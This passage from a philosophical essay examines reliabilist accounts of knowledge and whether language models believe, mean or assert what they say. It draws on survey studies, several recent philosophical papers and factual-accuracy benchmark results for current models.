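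Blindsight comes closer to the cases philosophers imagine. In 1974 Lawrence Weiskrantz and his colleagues described a patient, D.B., who had lost part of his visual cortex in surgery and said he saw nothing in much of the left half of his visual field. When they asked him to guess, he pointed quite accurately at lights there and could often tell an X from an O. He was surprised to learn how well he had done. Some researchers suspect that patients like him have faint conscious vision that they are reluctant to report. Even if they don't, D.B. resembles Albert more than Norman. He answered because he was asked to guess, and it is doubtful that he believed his answers. Once he had heard his results, he also had some reason to trust his guesses.

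### What people say about the cases

Lehrer expected his readers to agree that Truetemp doesn't know the temperature. In 2008, Swain, Alexander and Weinberg asked about 220 students about a similar man, Charles. A falling rock has rewired his brain so that his estimates of the temperature are always right, but he doesn't know this. The students rated, on a scale of 1 to 5, how strongly they agreed that Charles knows the temperature. They agreed less if they had just read about a clear case of knowledge, and more if they had just read about someone who makes a lucky guess about a coin toss. Swain and her colleagues concluded that such unstable judgements are not good evidence against reliabilism.

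Studies like this one attracted enormous attention, as Knobe (2021) recalls, but the effect of order has not held up well. *The Stability of Philosophical Intuitions* (2019) reports failed attempts to reproduce it. Another team later ran three larger experiments online, leaving out people with philosophy degrees, current philosophy students and anyone who had misread the story:

| Story and participants | Answer | Story alone | After clear knowledge | After a lucky guess |
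|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling rock, about 220 students (2008) | Average agreement, 1 to 5 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| Falling rock, 1,626 adults | Average agreement, 1 to 5 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Falling rock, 555 adults | Said he knows | 39% | 41% | 57% |
| Lehrer's device, 555 adults | Said he knows | 61% | 65% | 68% |

Order made a substantial difference in only one of the three later experiments, where people read the falling-rock story and had to answer yes or no. But the table shows that answers also varied with the response format and the story. When people read the falling-rock story on its own and answered on a scale, they leaned towards saying that Charles knows. When they had to say yes or no, most said that he doesn't. Another group read a story almost identical to Lehrer's, and 61 per cent said that the man knows the temperature, although Lehrer's own answer was "surely not".

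Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2011), in *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*, tested a version of Radford's case. Kate has studied hard for a history exam and recited the date of Queen Elizabeth's death to a friend hours earlier. When the teacher says there is a minute left, she panics, can't recall the date, decides she will have to guess, and writes 1603. The experimenters asked passers-by at the University of Wisconsin at Madison one question each, with thirty people per question. Eighty-seven per cent said that Kate knew the date, but only 37 per cent of a separate group said that she believed it. Across this and four other stories about people whose behaviour or feelings don't match what they have learned, 77 per cent attributed knowledge and 41 per cent attributed belief. Another researcher repeated the Kate experiment with similar results, and *God Knows (but Does God Believe?)*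 (2013) reports four further studies that challenge the assumption that knowledge requires belief.

Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel suggest that knowing is a capacity to get something right, while believing is a tendency to act and think accordingly. On this view, panic takes away Kate's tendency but leaves her capacity, much as a juggler may know how to juggle six balls but usually drop one. A simpler explanation is that people hear "believe" as "feel sure". When another group read the story and was asked whether Kate *thought* that Elizabeth died in 1603, 77 per cent said yes. The experimenters reply that some people may have taken "think" to mean "guess". Rose and Schaffer (2013), in *Knowledge entails dispositional belief*, argue that Kate does have a dispositional belief, the kind we attribute to someone who is asleep or thinking about something else. When they made clear that they meant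 this kind of belief, people's answers fitted the usual view that knowledge requires belief.

Whether or not Kate believed her answer, most people said that she knew the date although she thought she was guessing. That counts against the recognition condition as an account of how people use the word "know". But this verdict is easier to accept for Kate than for Albert, because she had remembered the date that same day and presumably knows that she usually remembers what she has studied. Sellars could say that she can vouch for her answer and that panic is briefly stopping her from doing so.

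### Why the cases pull towards denying knowledge

Goldman agreed that Truetemp and a clairvoyant like Norman seem not to know, and tried to explain why without giving up reliabilism. He suggested that we judge a belief by comparing how it was formed with familiar good examples, such as seeing and remembering, and bad ones, such as wishful thinking. We came to count the good examples as good because they are reliable. Clairvoyance and brain implants don't resemble any of them, so we don't credit them with producing knowledge, even in stories where they are reliable. Nagel objects that this doesn't explain why we react negatively to these cases rather than having no clear reaction.

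Her own explanation starts from the difference between automatic thinking, such as recognising a friend's face, and deliberate thinking, such as doing long division. Deliberate thinking works on what is consciously in mind, so its reliability depends on having the right things in mind. We can also use either kind of thinking to check where our thoughts come from. Someone asked over coffee what she had for breakfast answers at once, guided by how vividly and easily the memory comes. If the police ask her the same question after a fatal poisoning, she will go over the morning carefully. We also tend to check strange thoughts carefully.

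Truetemp's thoughts about the temperature are strange, and Lehrer says that Truetemp accepts them. Readers therefore naturally imagine him considering these thoughts, finding nothing in their favour, and accepting them anyway, which is a bad way to form beliefs. He is right because the device happens to be accurate, and he would have accepted the thoughts even if it had read too high. On this interpretation, Truetemp is not reliable, and a reliabilist can agree that he doesn't know the temperature.

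But perhaps Norman and Truetemp never stop to consider their thoughts. Nagel replies that readers then find it hard to judge them fairly. BonJour asks what Norman would find if he looked for reasons, and readers who are worrying about that tend to judge Norman as though he were looking, because people often project their own concerns onto others without noticing. BonJour criticises Norman only for *keeping* the belief. Nagel thinks Norman could not have done anything wrong when the belief first came to him, since he had no control over it.

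Lehrer could redesign the device so that it makes Truetemp accept its readings only while they are accurate. Nagel answers that accepting a thought, in the familiar sense, works through what is available to consciousness, so the new mechanism would be an arbitrary addition. This is the weakest part of her argument, because Lehrer is entitled to invent an unfamiliar process, and one that shuts down when it stops being accurate seems reliable by any ordinary standard.

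The surveys don't clearly support her either. Lehrer's story describes Truetemp as accepting his thoughts unreflectively, which on Nagel's account should lead people to deny that he knows. Yet the version with those words drew more attributions of knowledge than the story about the falling rock, which doesn't mention acceptance. The two stories differ in other ways, though. Lehrer's states that the process is reliable, and the falling-rock story mentions that Charles has no further reasons for his belief, which might prompt readers to look for some.

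Nagel points out that in ordinary perception and memory, people's confidence responds to cues that tend to go with accuracy, such as how easily an answer comes. Truetemp's confidence doesn't respond to any such cues. This difference offers a reply to the objection that a four-year-old whose eyes began to mislead her about colours would probably go on believing them, just as Truetemp would go on accepting false readings. One could also use it to form a requirement weaker than Sellars's, that a speaker's confidence must vary with her accuracy, whether or not she knows that it does. The four-year-old could meet this requirement, and a language model might too, if it has internal signals of its own accuracy.

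Reliabilists should not dismiss judgements about cases altogether, because, as Nagel says, their own theory owes much of its appeal to agreeing with them. But some of these judgements deserve more weight than others. People have a lot of practice in deciding what small children know and none in deciding what clairvoyants know, so their judgement about the four-year-old and the cup is better evidence than their judgement about Norman and the President.

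Even a clear majority in a survey is hard to interpret, because people may be using "know" in its weak sense. Some of the 61 per cent may have meant only that Truetemp, the man with the device, would get the temperature right. Philosophers who want to test for the stronger sense could ask whether he knows the temperature or is merely right about it, though that question might push people towards the stricter answer. We also can't learn from a survey how much we *should* require of a speaker. Even if everyone agreed that Truetemp knows the temperature, somebody who had to rely on his word would still need a reason to do so.

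### Two grades of knowledge

Sosa's distinction between animal and reflective knowledge seems to partly satisfy both those who say these speakers know and those who deny it. Reflective knowledge requires a reliable source, and the belief must also fit coherently into the person's own perspective, which includes some view of how she gets such beliefs and how far to trust them. Norman, Truetemp and the four-year-old have only animal knowledge. The woman in the mill has animal knowledge at first, and gains reflective knowledge once the foreman has checked her and told her the results.

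De Brasi objects that Sosa's distinction between animal and reflective knowledge doesn't explain why Norm seems to know and Norman doesn't, since both have animal knowledge and neither has reflective knowledge. This is a problem only for people who share De Brasi's verdicts on the two cases. More generally, the distinction isn't neutral. By calling the four-year-old's state a grade of *knowledge*, Sosa accepts the reliabilists' answer to the original question and then adds reflective knowledge as a further goal for her. Sellars would say that her belief about the cup isn't knowledge of any grade, because she can't yet vouch for it.

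Hilary Kornblith doubts that reflective knowledge is better than unreflective knowledge. Nagel cites him for the point that reliability secured by conscious reasoning is not inherently superior to reliability secured in other ways. Kornblith treats reflection as one more way of forming beliefs, whose value depends on whether it makes us more accurate. In *On Reflection* (2012), he argues that it often doesn't. People who examine their reasons may just find flattering explanations for what they already believe, and become more confident without being right more often. He also argues that if a belief is suspect until we have reflected on it, the beliefs we form while reflecting should be suspect too.

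The woman who marked her own ten skeins is a good example for Kornblith. Her view of herself as an excellent judge of colour is coherent, but it rests on a test she couldn't have failed. The foreman's test gives that view proper support, though it doesn't make her any better at recognising green. It does let her tell a buyer how far to trust her calls, and perhaps warn him when the lamps change. Kornblith can say that this is further knowledge, about her own eyesight, rather than a higher grade of knowledge about yarn. That seems right, and it leaves Sosa with a useful name for what Sellars wanted speakers to have, but no argument that they need it to know what colour a skein is.

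## Whether a language model asserts or believes anything

Norman, Truetemp and the four-year-old all believe something, and philosophers disagree about what else they need in order to know it. We can't assume that a language model believes anything. Reliabilists require a reliably formed belief, Sellars requires a report whose speaker means something by it, and Brandom requires a claim that others can credit to the speaker. So if models make no claims and have no beliefs, one that answers 99 questions in 100 correctly would be a very good instrument, but we would have no reason to say that it knows the answers.

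Anyone who thinks Kate knew the date of Queen Elizabeth's death without believing it could leave aside whether a language model believes anything. But they would still have to ask whether the model understands anything, because Kate understood what she wrote.

Assertion, meaning and belief don't always occur together. A liar asserts what she doesn't believe, most people believe many things they never say, and a sentence in a phrasebook has a meaning although nobody is asserting it. So an argument that language models lack one of these doesn't by itself show that they lack the others.

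### Continuing a text

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, starts by observing that a network performs the same operation whether a reader would take the result as a fact about the world, a line from a nursery rhyme or a fact about a novel. It makes "Neil Armstrong" likely after "The first person to walk on the Moon was", "little star" likely after "Twinkle twinkle", and "the Shire" likely after a sentence about where Frodo Baggins returned once the ring was destroyed.

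His argument that such a network has no beliefs runs roughly as follows:

1. A bare model, before anyone builds a chatbot around it, only computes which words are likely to follow others.
2. Knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. (Someone who knows that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle" does not thereby know *that twinkle twinkle little*, which makes no sense.)
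3. Nothing has beliefs about the world unless it can revise them in the light of evidence from the world.
4. A bare model has nothing outside its text to check its words against, so it can't do this.

A chatbot combines a language model with the software that runs the conversation. Shanahan thinks it makes sense to ask whether this whole system has beliefs, but in 2022 he answered that a simple chatbot does not.

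In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) call it the "redescription fallacy" to infer that predicting text is all a model does because it learned by predicting text. This inference overlooks later training, which rewards other things, such as helpful answers. It also confuses the goal of training with what the trained system does. Natural selection favoured animals that left more offspring, but "leaving offspring" is a poor description of how an owl finds a mouse in the dark.

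Shanahan had partly anticipated this. He said that a model trained on people's ratings still predicts what comes next, but in a body of text skewed towards what the raters like. He also allowed that training might produce mechanisms nobody had planned, but he denied that any mechanism inside a bare model could be sensitive to whether a sentence is true. So the first two steps establish little without the last two. His examples are also weaker than they look, since a current assistant will readily explain that Frodo is a character in a novel and Armstrong was a real man. The trained system treats the two names differently even though the basic operation is the same.

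In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan explained that he is interested in when it is appropriate to use the word "belief", and that he had never meant to say that models are *just* predictors and so can't have beliefs. He thinks the word's original use is in situations where somebody finds something out and then speaks and acts differently. For example, we ask whether a pot is full of water, and a person goes over, looks in and tells us. A simple chatbot can't do that. We can use the word with fewer caveats for a system that takes in pictures, fewer still for one that can look up web pages or run programs, and fewest for one that controls a robot or moves about a virtual world.

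John was able to check the tie's colour when Jim took him outside to look at it. A current assistant can't take a tie outside, but it can ask for a photograph taken in daylight and withdraw what it said if the photograph shows a different colour. By Shanahan's standard, it is more natural to say that such an assistant has beliefs than it was to say so of the chatbots of 2022. He would still urge caution, because these systems, unlike people, don't learn to talk while living among the things they talk about.

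### Meaning without intentions

Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025) make a more radical argument in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, one that would make the question about belief almost irrelevant to what models say. They argue that what a speaker says with her words depends on her intentions, and that language models don't have intentions of the right kind. If both premises are true, a model that produces "The tie is green" has not said that the tie is green, or anything else.

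Hattangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with ambiguous words. Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Her listeners can see the cricket bat and would naturally take her to mean that. Most people would still say that her statement is false, so what she said seems to depend on what she had in mind. They then generalise, arguing that any string of letters could have meant anything, so a speaker must somehow pick out one set of conventions for using it.

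Small children don't think about conventions when they talk. To allow for this, the required intentions can be implicit. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the piece of sports equipment. Her implicit intention consists in the animal concept having led her to speak.

Hattangadi and Schoubye argue that a model couldn't have something similar. They point out that software first splits text into fragments that often don't match words, and gives each fragment a number. The letters of "bat" get the same encoding whichever kind of bat the text is about. Training then rewards the network for predicting fragments, so if it has any implicit beliefs, they are about which fragments go together.

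This is true of what goes into the network but not of what happens next. Millière and Buckner explain that the list of numbers for each fragment starts out generic, and that each layer of the network adjusts it to reflect the surrounding text. By the later layers, the numbers for "bat" in a passage about caves can differ from those for "bat" in a passage about cricket, and the difference can affect what the network writes next. The two sets of numbers look a good deal like two concepts, one of which explains the output. Hattangadi and Schoubye can answer that these numbers still track only patterns among words and can be interpreted in endlessly many ways. But one could say the same about patterns of firing in Sita's brain if one left out her surroundings and history.

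Some philosophers think a speaker's surroundings and history settle what her words refer to. Suppose Lucy, who has never heard of Peano, reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. In fact, Gödel proved it. When Lucy repeats the claim to her teacher, she says something false about Peano, even though the only thing she believes about him is wrong. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that she refers to him because she picked up his name from people who use it for him, and that a model may do so in the same way. In their 2021 book *Making AI Intelligible*, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go further and leave attitudes such as belief out of their account of reference altogether. In their view, a system can refer to the main causal source of the information it received in training.

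Hattangadi and Schoubye object that Lucy must at least intend to use the name as others do. Saul Kripke, whose work inspired this approach, said that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark is no longer referring to the emperor. They also point out that millions of people are called Muhammad. If a famous boxer is the main source of what a model has absorbed about the name, then on Cappelen and Dever's principle a bank's chatbot that tells a customer called Muhammad his credit score would be talking about the boxer. This is a good objection to the principle as it stands, but it would be less of a problem if the principle took account of the customer's details, which are in the chatbot's input and shape its answer.

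Another reply compares a model with a photocopier. A photocopier has no intentions, but a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is as meaningful as the original. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald suggest that what models write gets its meaning from human writing in a somewhat similar way. Hattangadi and Schoubye accept that the photocopy is meaningful, because it preserves what Carson wrote. But they think a model is sensitive only to the statistics of its training text. If people had written the same marks in a language where those marks meant something quite different, training would have produced the same model. The photocopier would also have made the same copies in that case, so the relevant difference must be that a model composes new sentences, which no author ever meant. A person who has learned a language also composes new sentences, so the dispute returns to whether the model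 has anything like a person's grasp of the words.

If Hattangadi and Schoubye are right, models can still be useful. An ant might leave a trail in the sand that looks like an English sentence, and a passer-by would read it as one. They think we read a chatbot's answers in the same way, pretending that a competent speaker wrote them, and that the pretence often leads us to true beliefs. A chatbot would then be like a thermometer, which we can learn from even though it asserts nothing.

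### Giving one's word

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, makes an argument about assertion that doesn't depend on whether models have beliefs. He is replying to people who say that if an airport employee's announcement is an assertion, the same announcement must be an assertion when a computer makes it, since passengers learn the same thing from it in the same way. He denies that they learn it in the same way:

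1. When one person successfully tells another something, the two are cooperating. The speaker takes account of what the hearer wants from the conversation and acts accordingly. Almotahari calls this disposition *discursive respect*.
2. In a joint activity that depends on cooperation, we owe this respect to anyone who has it for us. Otherwise we are taking advantage of them.
3. We don't owe it to language models. Someone who walks off while a friend is in the middle of a sentence should apologise, but someone who closes a browser tab while a chatbot is answering has nothing to apologise for.
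4. So models don't have discursive respect for us, and without it they can't make assertions.

He says we can still learn from models, as we learn from reliable clocks or the alarm calls of monkeys. Models would then be "indicators" rather than "informants", terms he borrows from the philosopher Edward Craig.

Almost everyone will agree that closing the browser tab on a model wrongs nobody, but one could explain this by the model's inability to be hurt. Almotahari suggests that we owe discursive respect only to creatures that disrespect can hurt, and that models can't be hurt in this way. Suppose something took careful account of what we wanted to know and answered accordingly, but nothing we did could hurt it. Closing the tab would wrong nobody, however well it had cooperated. The argument's second step, that discursive respect creates an obligation in return, seems true of people because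 they can be hurt or cheated, so it may not extend to something that can't be. Almotahari could insist that nothing counts as discursive respect unless it creates such an obligation. That would save the argument, but then the argument wouldn't show that anything is missing from how the model deals with its user's question.

Almotahari also uses "assertion" in a narrow sense. He says that very young children often can't speak cooperatively, and that they pass on knowledge in another way. So a toddler who tells her mother that the cup is green might not be asserting anything in his sense. She could still believe what she says, and he allows that models might have beliefs too.

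Almotahari also argues that a model without discursive respect doesn't understand truth, because understanding truth requires knowing how to guide one's statements by it for a listener's benefit, and such a model doesn't know how. He compares it to a person who can sort finished chess games into wins and losses but has no idea that players try to win, and so doesn't understand what winning is. If he is right, it is hard to see how the model could understand an English sentence. The comparison is good, but the conclusion rests on the earlier argument about what we owe to models. Someone who doubts that a speaker must be vulnerable to cooperate will doubt even more that it must be vulnerable to grasp what truth is.

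Butlin and Viebahn (2025) set a different test in *AI Assertion*. To make assertions, something must produce outputs whose function is to describe how things are, and the people it deals with must be able to sanction it. The second requirement is there because assertion is a social practice with rules. If a man keeps telling his friends false things, they will stop believing him, and he will mind. A model's users can also stop believing it, and its developers can retrain it. It is much less clear whether either response is a sanction on the model or only a decision about how to use or repair it.

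### Accounts on which models can believe

Several theories of belief don't require anything that models obviously lack. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett in holding that a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by treating it as an agent with that belief. We often talk about gadgets this way. Someone may say that his watch doesn't realise the clocks have changed but, as Shanahan remarks, nobody asks a watch to get it right next time. People do ask this of an assistant, and the request often works for the rest of the conversation. Attributing beliefs to an assistant therefore helps us predict more of its behaviour than attributing them to a watch does.

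Another theory, associated with Jerry Fodor, holds that to believe something is to have a sentence stored in one's head that plays the right part in what one does. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) applies this theory to language agents, systems that keep a written memory and use a language model to act on it. If the memory contains "The tie is green", that sentence is meaningful and helps to cause the agent's behavior much as a belief would. On this view, the agent's language of thought is English. A label on the tie is also a meaningful sentence that affects what people do, but it is not a belief, so the argument depends heavily on whether the sentence in memory has the right *kind* of effects on the agent.

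*AI Wellbeing* concludes that a wide range of theories of belief imply that language agents can have beliefs. One exception is a theory that defines belief by whatever role science finds it plays in human psychology. On that theory, we can't say whether an agent has beliefs until we know more about how human beliefs work and whether anything in the agent works similarly.

Broersen (2025), in *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots*, disagrees about belief. He thinks that believing something means committing to its truth while unsure of it, and he finds it hard to see either the commitment or the hesitation in a model. He accepts that a chatbot has knowledge in the sense that a text contains knowledge, but holds that a text's author, not the text, has the beliefs. He also argues that a chatbot doesn't base what it says on its knowledge, and that more training of the same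 kind won't change this.

Researchers can test something close to that last claim, at least for grammar. Given "The keys to the cabinet", a good model continues with "are" rather than "is". Millière and Buckner describe experiments that look for a pattern inside the network carrying information about whether the subject is singular or plural, then remove only that information. In one such study, the model became worse at matching verbs to subjects, so it had been using the information. When a model makes a mistake, researchers can also check whether the pattern wrongly registers "singular" and whether correcting the pattern corrects the verb. If both are true, the pattern caused the error and plausibly also misrepresented the sentence.

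This shows that a system trained to predict text can pick up information and use it in what it writes, though it doesn't refute Broersen, who is concerned with knowledge of facts rather than grammar. Whether the system's internal states can also be about ties and countries is more controversial, because predicting text seems to require only keeping track of text. Millière and Dimitri Coelho Mollo have argued that later training on people's preferences can give some of those states the function of tracking the world.

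### "The tie is green"

Brandom counts a response as a belief only if the responder can use it as a premise and as a conclusion. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, argue that his theory of meaning suits language models well. The theory explains a sentence's meaning by its place in reasoning rather than its link to a thing in the world, and we can apply it without first settling whether the speaker has intentions.

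Suppose a shopkeeper tells an assistant that the tie in the window is green. For the assistant to believe this by Brandom's test, it must be able to handle a good many questions besides "What colour is the tie?":

| | For "The tie is green" |
|---|---|
| What follows | The tie has a colour. A customer who wants anything but green won't want it. |
| What it excludes | The tie is blue all over. |
| What would support it | The tie is emerald. It looked green outside in daylight. |
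| What would support it only weakly | It looked green under an unfamiliar lamp. |
| What doesn't follow | The tie is silk. The shop has no blue ties. |

The last two rows matter as much as the others. A program that agreed with everything would get the first row right, and John could have filled in every row except the fourth before he bought his lamp. Current assistants answer such questions easily when someone asks them one at a time. It is less certain that they use the claim when nobody reminds them of it, for instance when a customer asks for something to go with a blue suit ten minutes later.

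Hattangadi and Schoubye object to basing meaning on inference at all. A logic student learns to infer A from "A and B", and "A and B" from A together with B. An electrical circuit's switches can follow the same pattern, but nothing the circuit does means "and". However, nobody who uses Brandom's test would apply it to a single word. The circuit can't tell a green tie from a blue one, or say what would count against a tie's being green. The more connections a system gets right, the less it resembles the circuit, although it is hard to say how many are enough for meaning.

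A model that has only dealt with text can infer "green" from "emerald", but it can't look at a tie and call it green. A woman blind from birth is in much the same position. She can learn from a friend that a tie is green, believe it, and advise a customer accordingly, so a person can have beliefs about colours without being able to see them. But neither she nor the model can *report* the tie's colour in Sellars's sense. A model that examines a photograph of the tie comes closer, provided that it answers "green" because the tie is green. Shanahan warned that a model might say "dog" only because the picture contains a kennel.

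### How well the inferences hold together

Passing the test once is not enough, because a believer has to be fairly consistent. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) describe one way researchers measure a model's degree of belief, which is to ask the same question many times and count the answers. If a model names David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* in 95 of 100 trials, researchers take it to be about 95 per cent confident. Keeling and Street think it plausible that models have degrees of belief, but they find the evidence inconclusive and doubt that this or any other current method would measure them correctly.

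The tie shows how such a count could mislead. Imagine that a model answers "green" 95 times in 100 when asked what colour the tie is, and "yes" 40 times in 100 when asked whether it is blue. A tie can't be green all over and blue all over, so nobody can coherently be 95 per cent confident of one and 40 per cent confident of the other. At least one of the figures must measure something other than confidence, such as a tendency to say yes. Repeating only one of the questions would not reveal this, however many times it was asked.

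Millière and Buckner report that models' success is often brittle and can collapse when the wording or structure of a task changes slightly. To find out why, researchers have trained networks on small artificial sets of sentences, which lets them control exactly what each network sees. Standard networks did almost perfectly when the test used a word as an object that had appeared in training only as a subject. But they failed almost completely when the test required a new structure, such as attaching "on the table" to the subject after training had attached such phrases only to the object. Work from 2024 traced some of these failures to accidental features of the test material, and the networks improved a good deal when researchers removed those features. In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a network on many small invented languages, and it matched people's accuracy on new instructions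 and even made similar mistakes. Critics, some writing in 2025, replied that it still failed on trivial variations of what it had learned.

These experiments concern sentence structure, and mostly networks much smaller than a current assistant, so they are only indirect evidence about whether an assistant will keep its claims about a tie consistent. They do suggest that a correct answer can be misleading, because a system may have learned what usually goes with a familiar form of words without learning what follows from the claim. Failures can also mislead, since a model, like Kate in her history exam, may stumble over a subject it grasps, perhaps because of an odd phrasing. People hold inconsistent beliefs too. It seems best to say that belief comes in degrees here, and that a model has a better claim to believe something if it draws the right consequences under many wordings rather than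 a few.

A further difficulty, according to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, is that changing the text in front of a model can easily change what it seems to believe, and models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a part. If a user writes that ties in this shop change colour at the door, the model may go along with it. John discovered his mistake because he was not prepared to believe this.

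### Who is speaking

An assistant that says on Monday that a tie is green and on Tuesday that it is blue has not necessarily contradicted itself. It depends partly on what information the assistant had each time. If the shopkeeper told it the colour only in Monday's conversation, then on Tuesday it may be guessing without any information about the tie. A contradiction about the capital of Austria would be harder to excuse, because the assistant does not need a user to tell it that.

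Within one conversation, a user can hold an assistant to what it said. The software feeds the whole exchange back into the network for each reply, so if the user objects that the assistant called the tie green a minute ago, it can defend or withdraw the claim. In a new conversation, the assistant usually has no record of the old one unless the developers have given it a memory. This doesn't by itself excuse the assistant, since a person who forgets what he said is still answerable for it. Brandom's account fits this well, because other people can keep track of a speaker's commitments for him, provided they know whose commitments they are.

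The network is one candidate for the thing that asserts or believes, but the same network may be running thousands of conversations at once and producing incompatible statements in them. Shanahan describes how developers turned a bare model into a chatbot by giving it the opening of a script, hidden from the user, in which a person talks to "BOT, a clever and knowledgeable AI agent". The network then continued the script. If the opening had described BOT as hopeless at geography, a likely continuation might have wrongly placed Uganda south of Rwanda. The network would be the same, so it would be odd to say that it now believed this.

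Perhaps, then, the speaker is the character. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) compares conversations with chatbots to role-playing games. Roberta plays the Ruthless Queen, and Callum plays Cadenza the Bard, who answers every question with a rambling speech about the meaning of life. Roberta can predict what Callum will say by thinking about Cadenza. But she also knows that Callum has his own beliefs and wishes, including a wish to keep the game going, and nobody thinks that Callum believes what Cadenza says. With a chatbot, it isn't clear that there is a player behind the character. If there isn't, one could conclude either that nobody believes what the character says or that the character's beliefs are the only ones there are. The second conclusion is more attractive when a model has been trained to answer as the same assistant in nearly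 every conversation, because a character that stays so constant begins to look like a personality.

For some purposes, the speaker is the company that uses the system. Butlin and Viebahn note that people can use AI systems to generate *proxy assertions* on their behalf. If a loudspeaker announces the wrong gate for a flight, passengers who miss it will blame the airport or the airline, whether the voice was live or computer-generated. Similarly, if a shop's AI assistant tells a customer that a tie is green and a blue one arrives, she will want her money back from the shop, even if nobody there had any belief about that tie.

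With a human speaker, one person understands the claim, believes it and answers for it. With an assistant, different parties can fill these roles. The system as it runs in a particular conversation, with its transcript and whatever memory it has, is the best candidate for having beliefs, because it draws the inferences. The company is the best candidate for answering for the claim. So we might reasonably say that a model believes the tie is green but that only the shop has asserted it.

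### Understanding a claim and knowing that it is true

A system that passes Brandom's test understands what it says, or does something close to it, but what it says may still be false. A model that wrongly puts Uganda to the south of Rwanda might correctly infer from this that a traveller driving south out of Rwanda would need Ugandan money. It would then understand the claim even though the claim is false. Invented facts in a chatbot's answers and high scores on a geography quiz are therefore both poor evidence of whether it understands what it says.

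One well-known argument seems to deny models both understanding and knowledge. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) imagine two people on separate islands who talk through an underwater cable, and a very clever octopus that taps the line. The octopus learns to predict what each person will say, but it has never seen anything on land, so Bender and Koller conclude that it can't grasp what their words mean. Gomes and Shyam (2024), in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, reply that knowledge doesn't need direct contact with the things it is about. Most people who know that Burundi is south of Rwanda, for example, have never been to either country. People put a great deal of knowledge into what they write, and one person's knowledge can be another's evidence for something new.

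This reply works better for knowledge than for understanding. A person who learns geography from an atlas already understands "south" and "country", whereas Bender and Koller doubt that the octopus understands such words. But if a model does understand what it has absorbed, never having been anywhere doesn't prevent it from knowing where Burundi is. It would have learned this from people's words, as we did, although its training text also contains mistakes, jokes and novels.

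## How reliable a model's answers are and what a listener can know from them

A model that learned Burundi's location from people's words was also trained on their mistakes. Whether it meets Sellars's reliability condition depends on how safely we can infer that an answer is true from the fact that the model gave it. Reliabilists would ask the same about its beliefs, if it has any. Tests of factual accuracy give some evidence about this, but their headline figure is usually not the one a listener needs.

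### Accuracy and reliability

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as one about Santa Anna's years as vice president of Mexico. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, a model's answer can be correct, incorrect or "not attempted". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports results for two of the company's smaller models. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested four larger ones at their default settings in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. A newer, independent test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, came out in October 2026 and covers business, law, health, science, the humanities and software.

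| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | o4-mini (OpenAI) | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% |
| SimpleQA | GPT-5-thinking-mini (OpenAI) | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% |
| SimpleQA | Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 37% | 30% | 33% | 55% |
| SimpleQA | Grok 4 (xAI) | 49% | 47% | 4% | 51% |
| SimpleQA | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 49% | 44% | 7% | 53% |
| SimpleQA | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 71% | 28% | 1% | 72% |
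| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 76% |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 59% | 5% | 37% | 93% |

Many of these percentages are calculated from rounded published scores, so they may be off by a percentage point. The last two rows count partly right answers as declined.

The models were probably all working from memory. Artificial Analysis describes its test as measuring factual recall, and OpenAI first ran SimpleQA on models that couldn't browse the web. By September 2025, OpenAI was reporting that some models get nearly 100 per cent on SimpleQA, presumably by looking up the answers.

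Developers usually advertise the first column, the share of all questions that a model gets right. Someone who receives an answer needs the last column, because she wants to learn the fact from the answer, like the person in the next room who hears the woman in the mill call "green". Models can rank differently in the two columns. Claude Fable 5.1 got more questions right than Gemini 4 Carbon, but about a quarter of the answers it gave were wrong, compared with about 7 per cent of Carbon's.

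A hallucination, in this field, is a plausible falsehood that a model states with confidence. Artificial Analysis calculates its published "hallucination rate" by dividing a model's wrong answers by all the questions it failed to get right, including those it declined. Claude Fable 5.1's rate is about 69 per cent, so when it didn't have the right answer, it usually gave a wrong one rather than declining. The rate doesn't measure how much of what the model says is false.

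Models have been getting better at this. On an earlier version of the same test, GPT-5.5 got 57 per cent right and about 37 per cent wrong, according to Artificial Analysis. Claude Fable 5.1 later got 67 per cent right and about 24 per cent wrong on that version.

### Which questions to count

For version 1.1, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, and most models' scores fell although the models had not changed. Test designers prefer hard questions because easy ones don't distinguish between models, so a score of 68 per cent is weak evidence of how often a model is right about capital cities.

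The reference class problem that the barn façades raised therefore applies to models too. Suppose a model answers 10,000 questions in a day, with these made-up results:

| Questions counted (invented figures) | Number | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 10,000 | 9,110 | 91% |
| Capital cities | 9,000 | 8,910 | 99% |
| Birth dates of obscure people | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |
| Obscure birth dates where rewording the question never changed the answer | 150 | 135 | 90% |
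| All other obscure birth dates | 850 | 65 | 8% |

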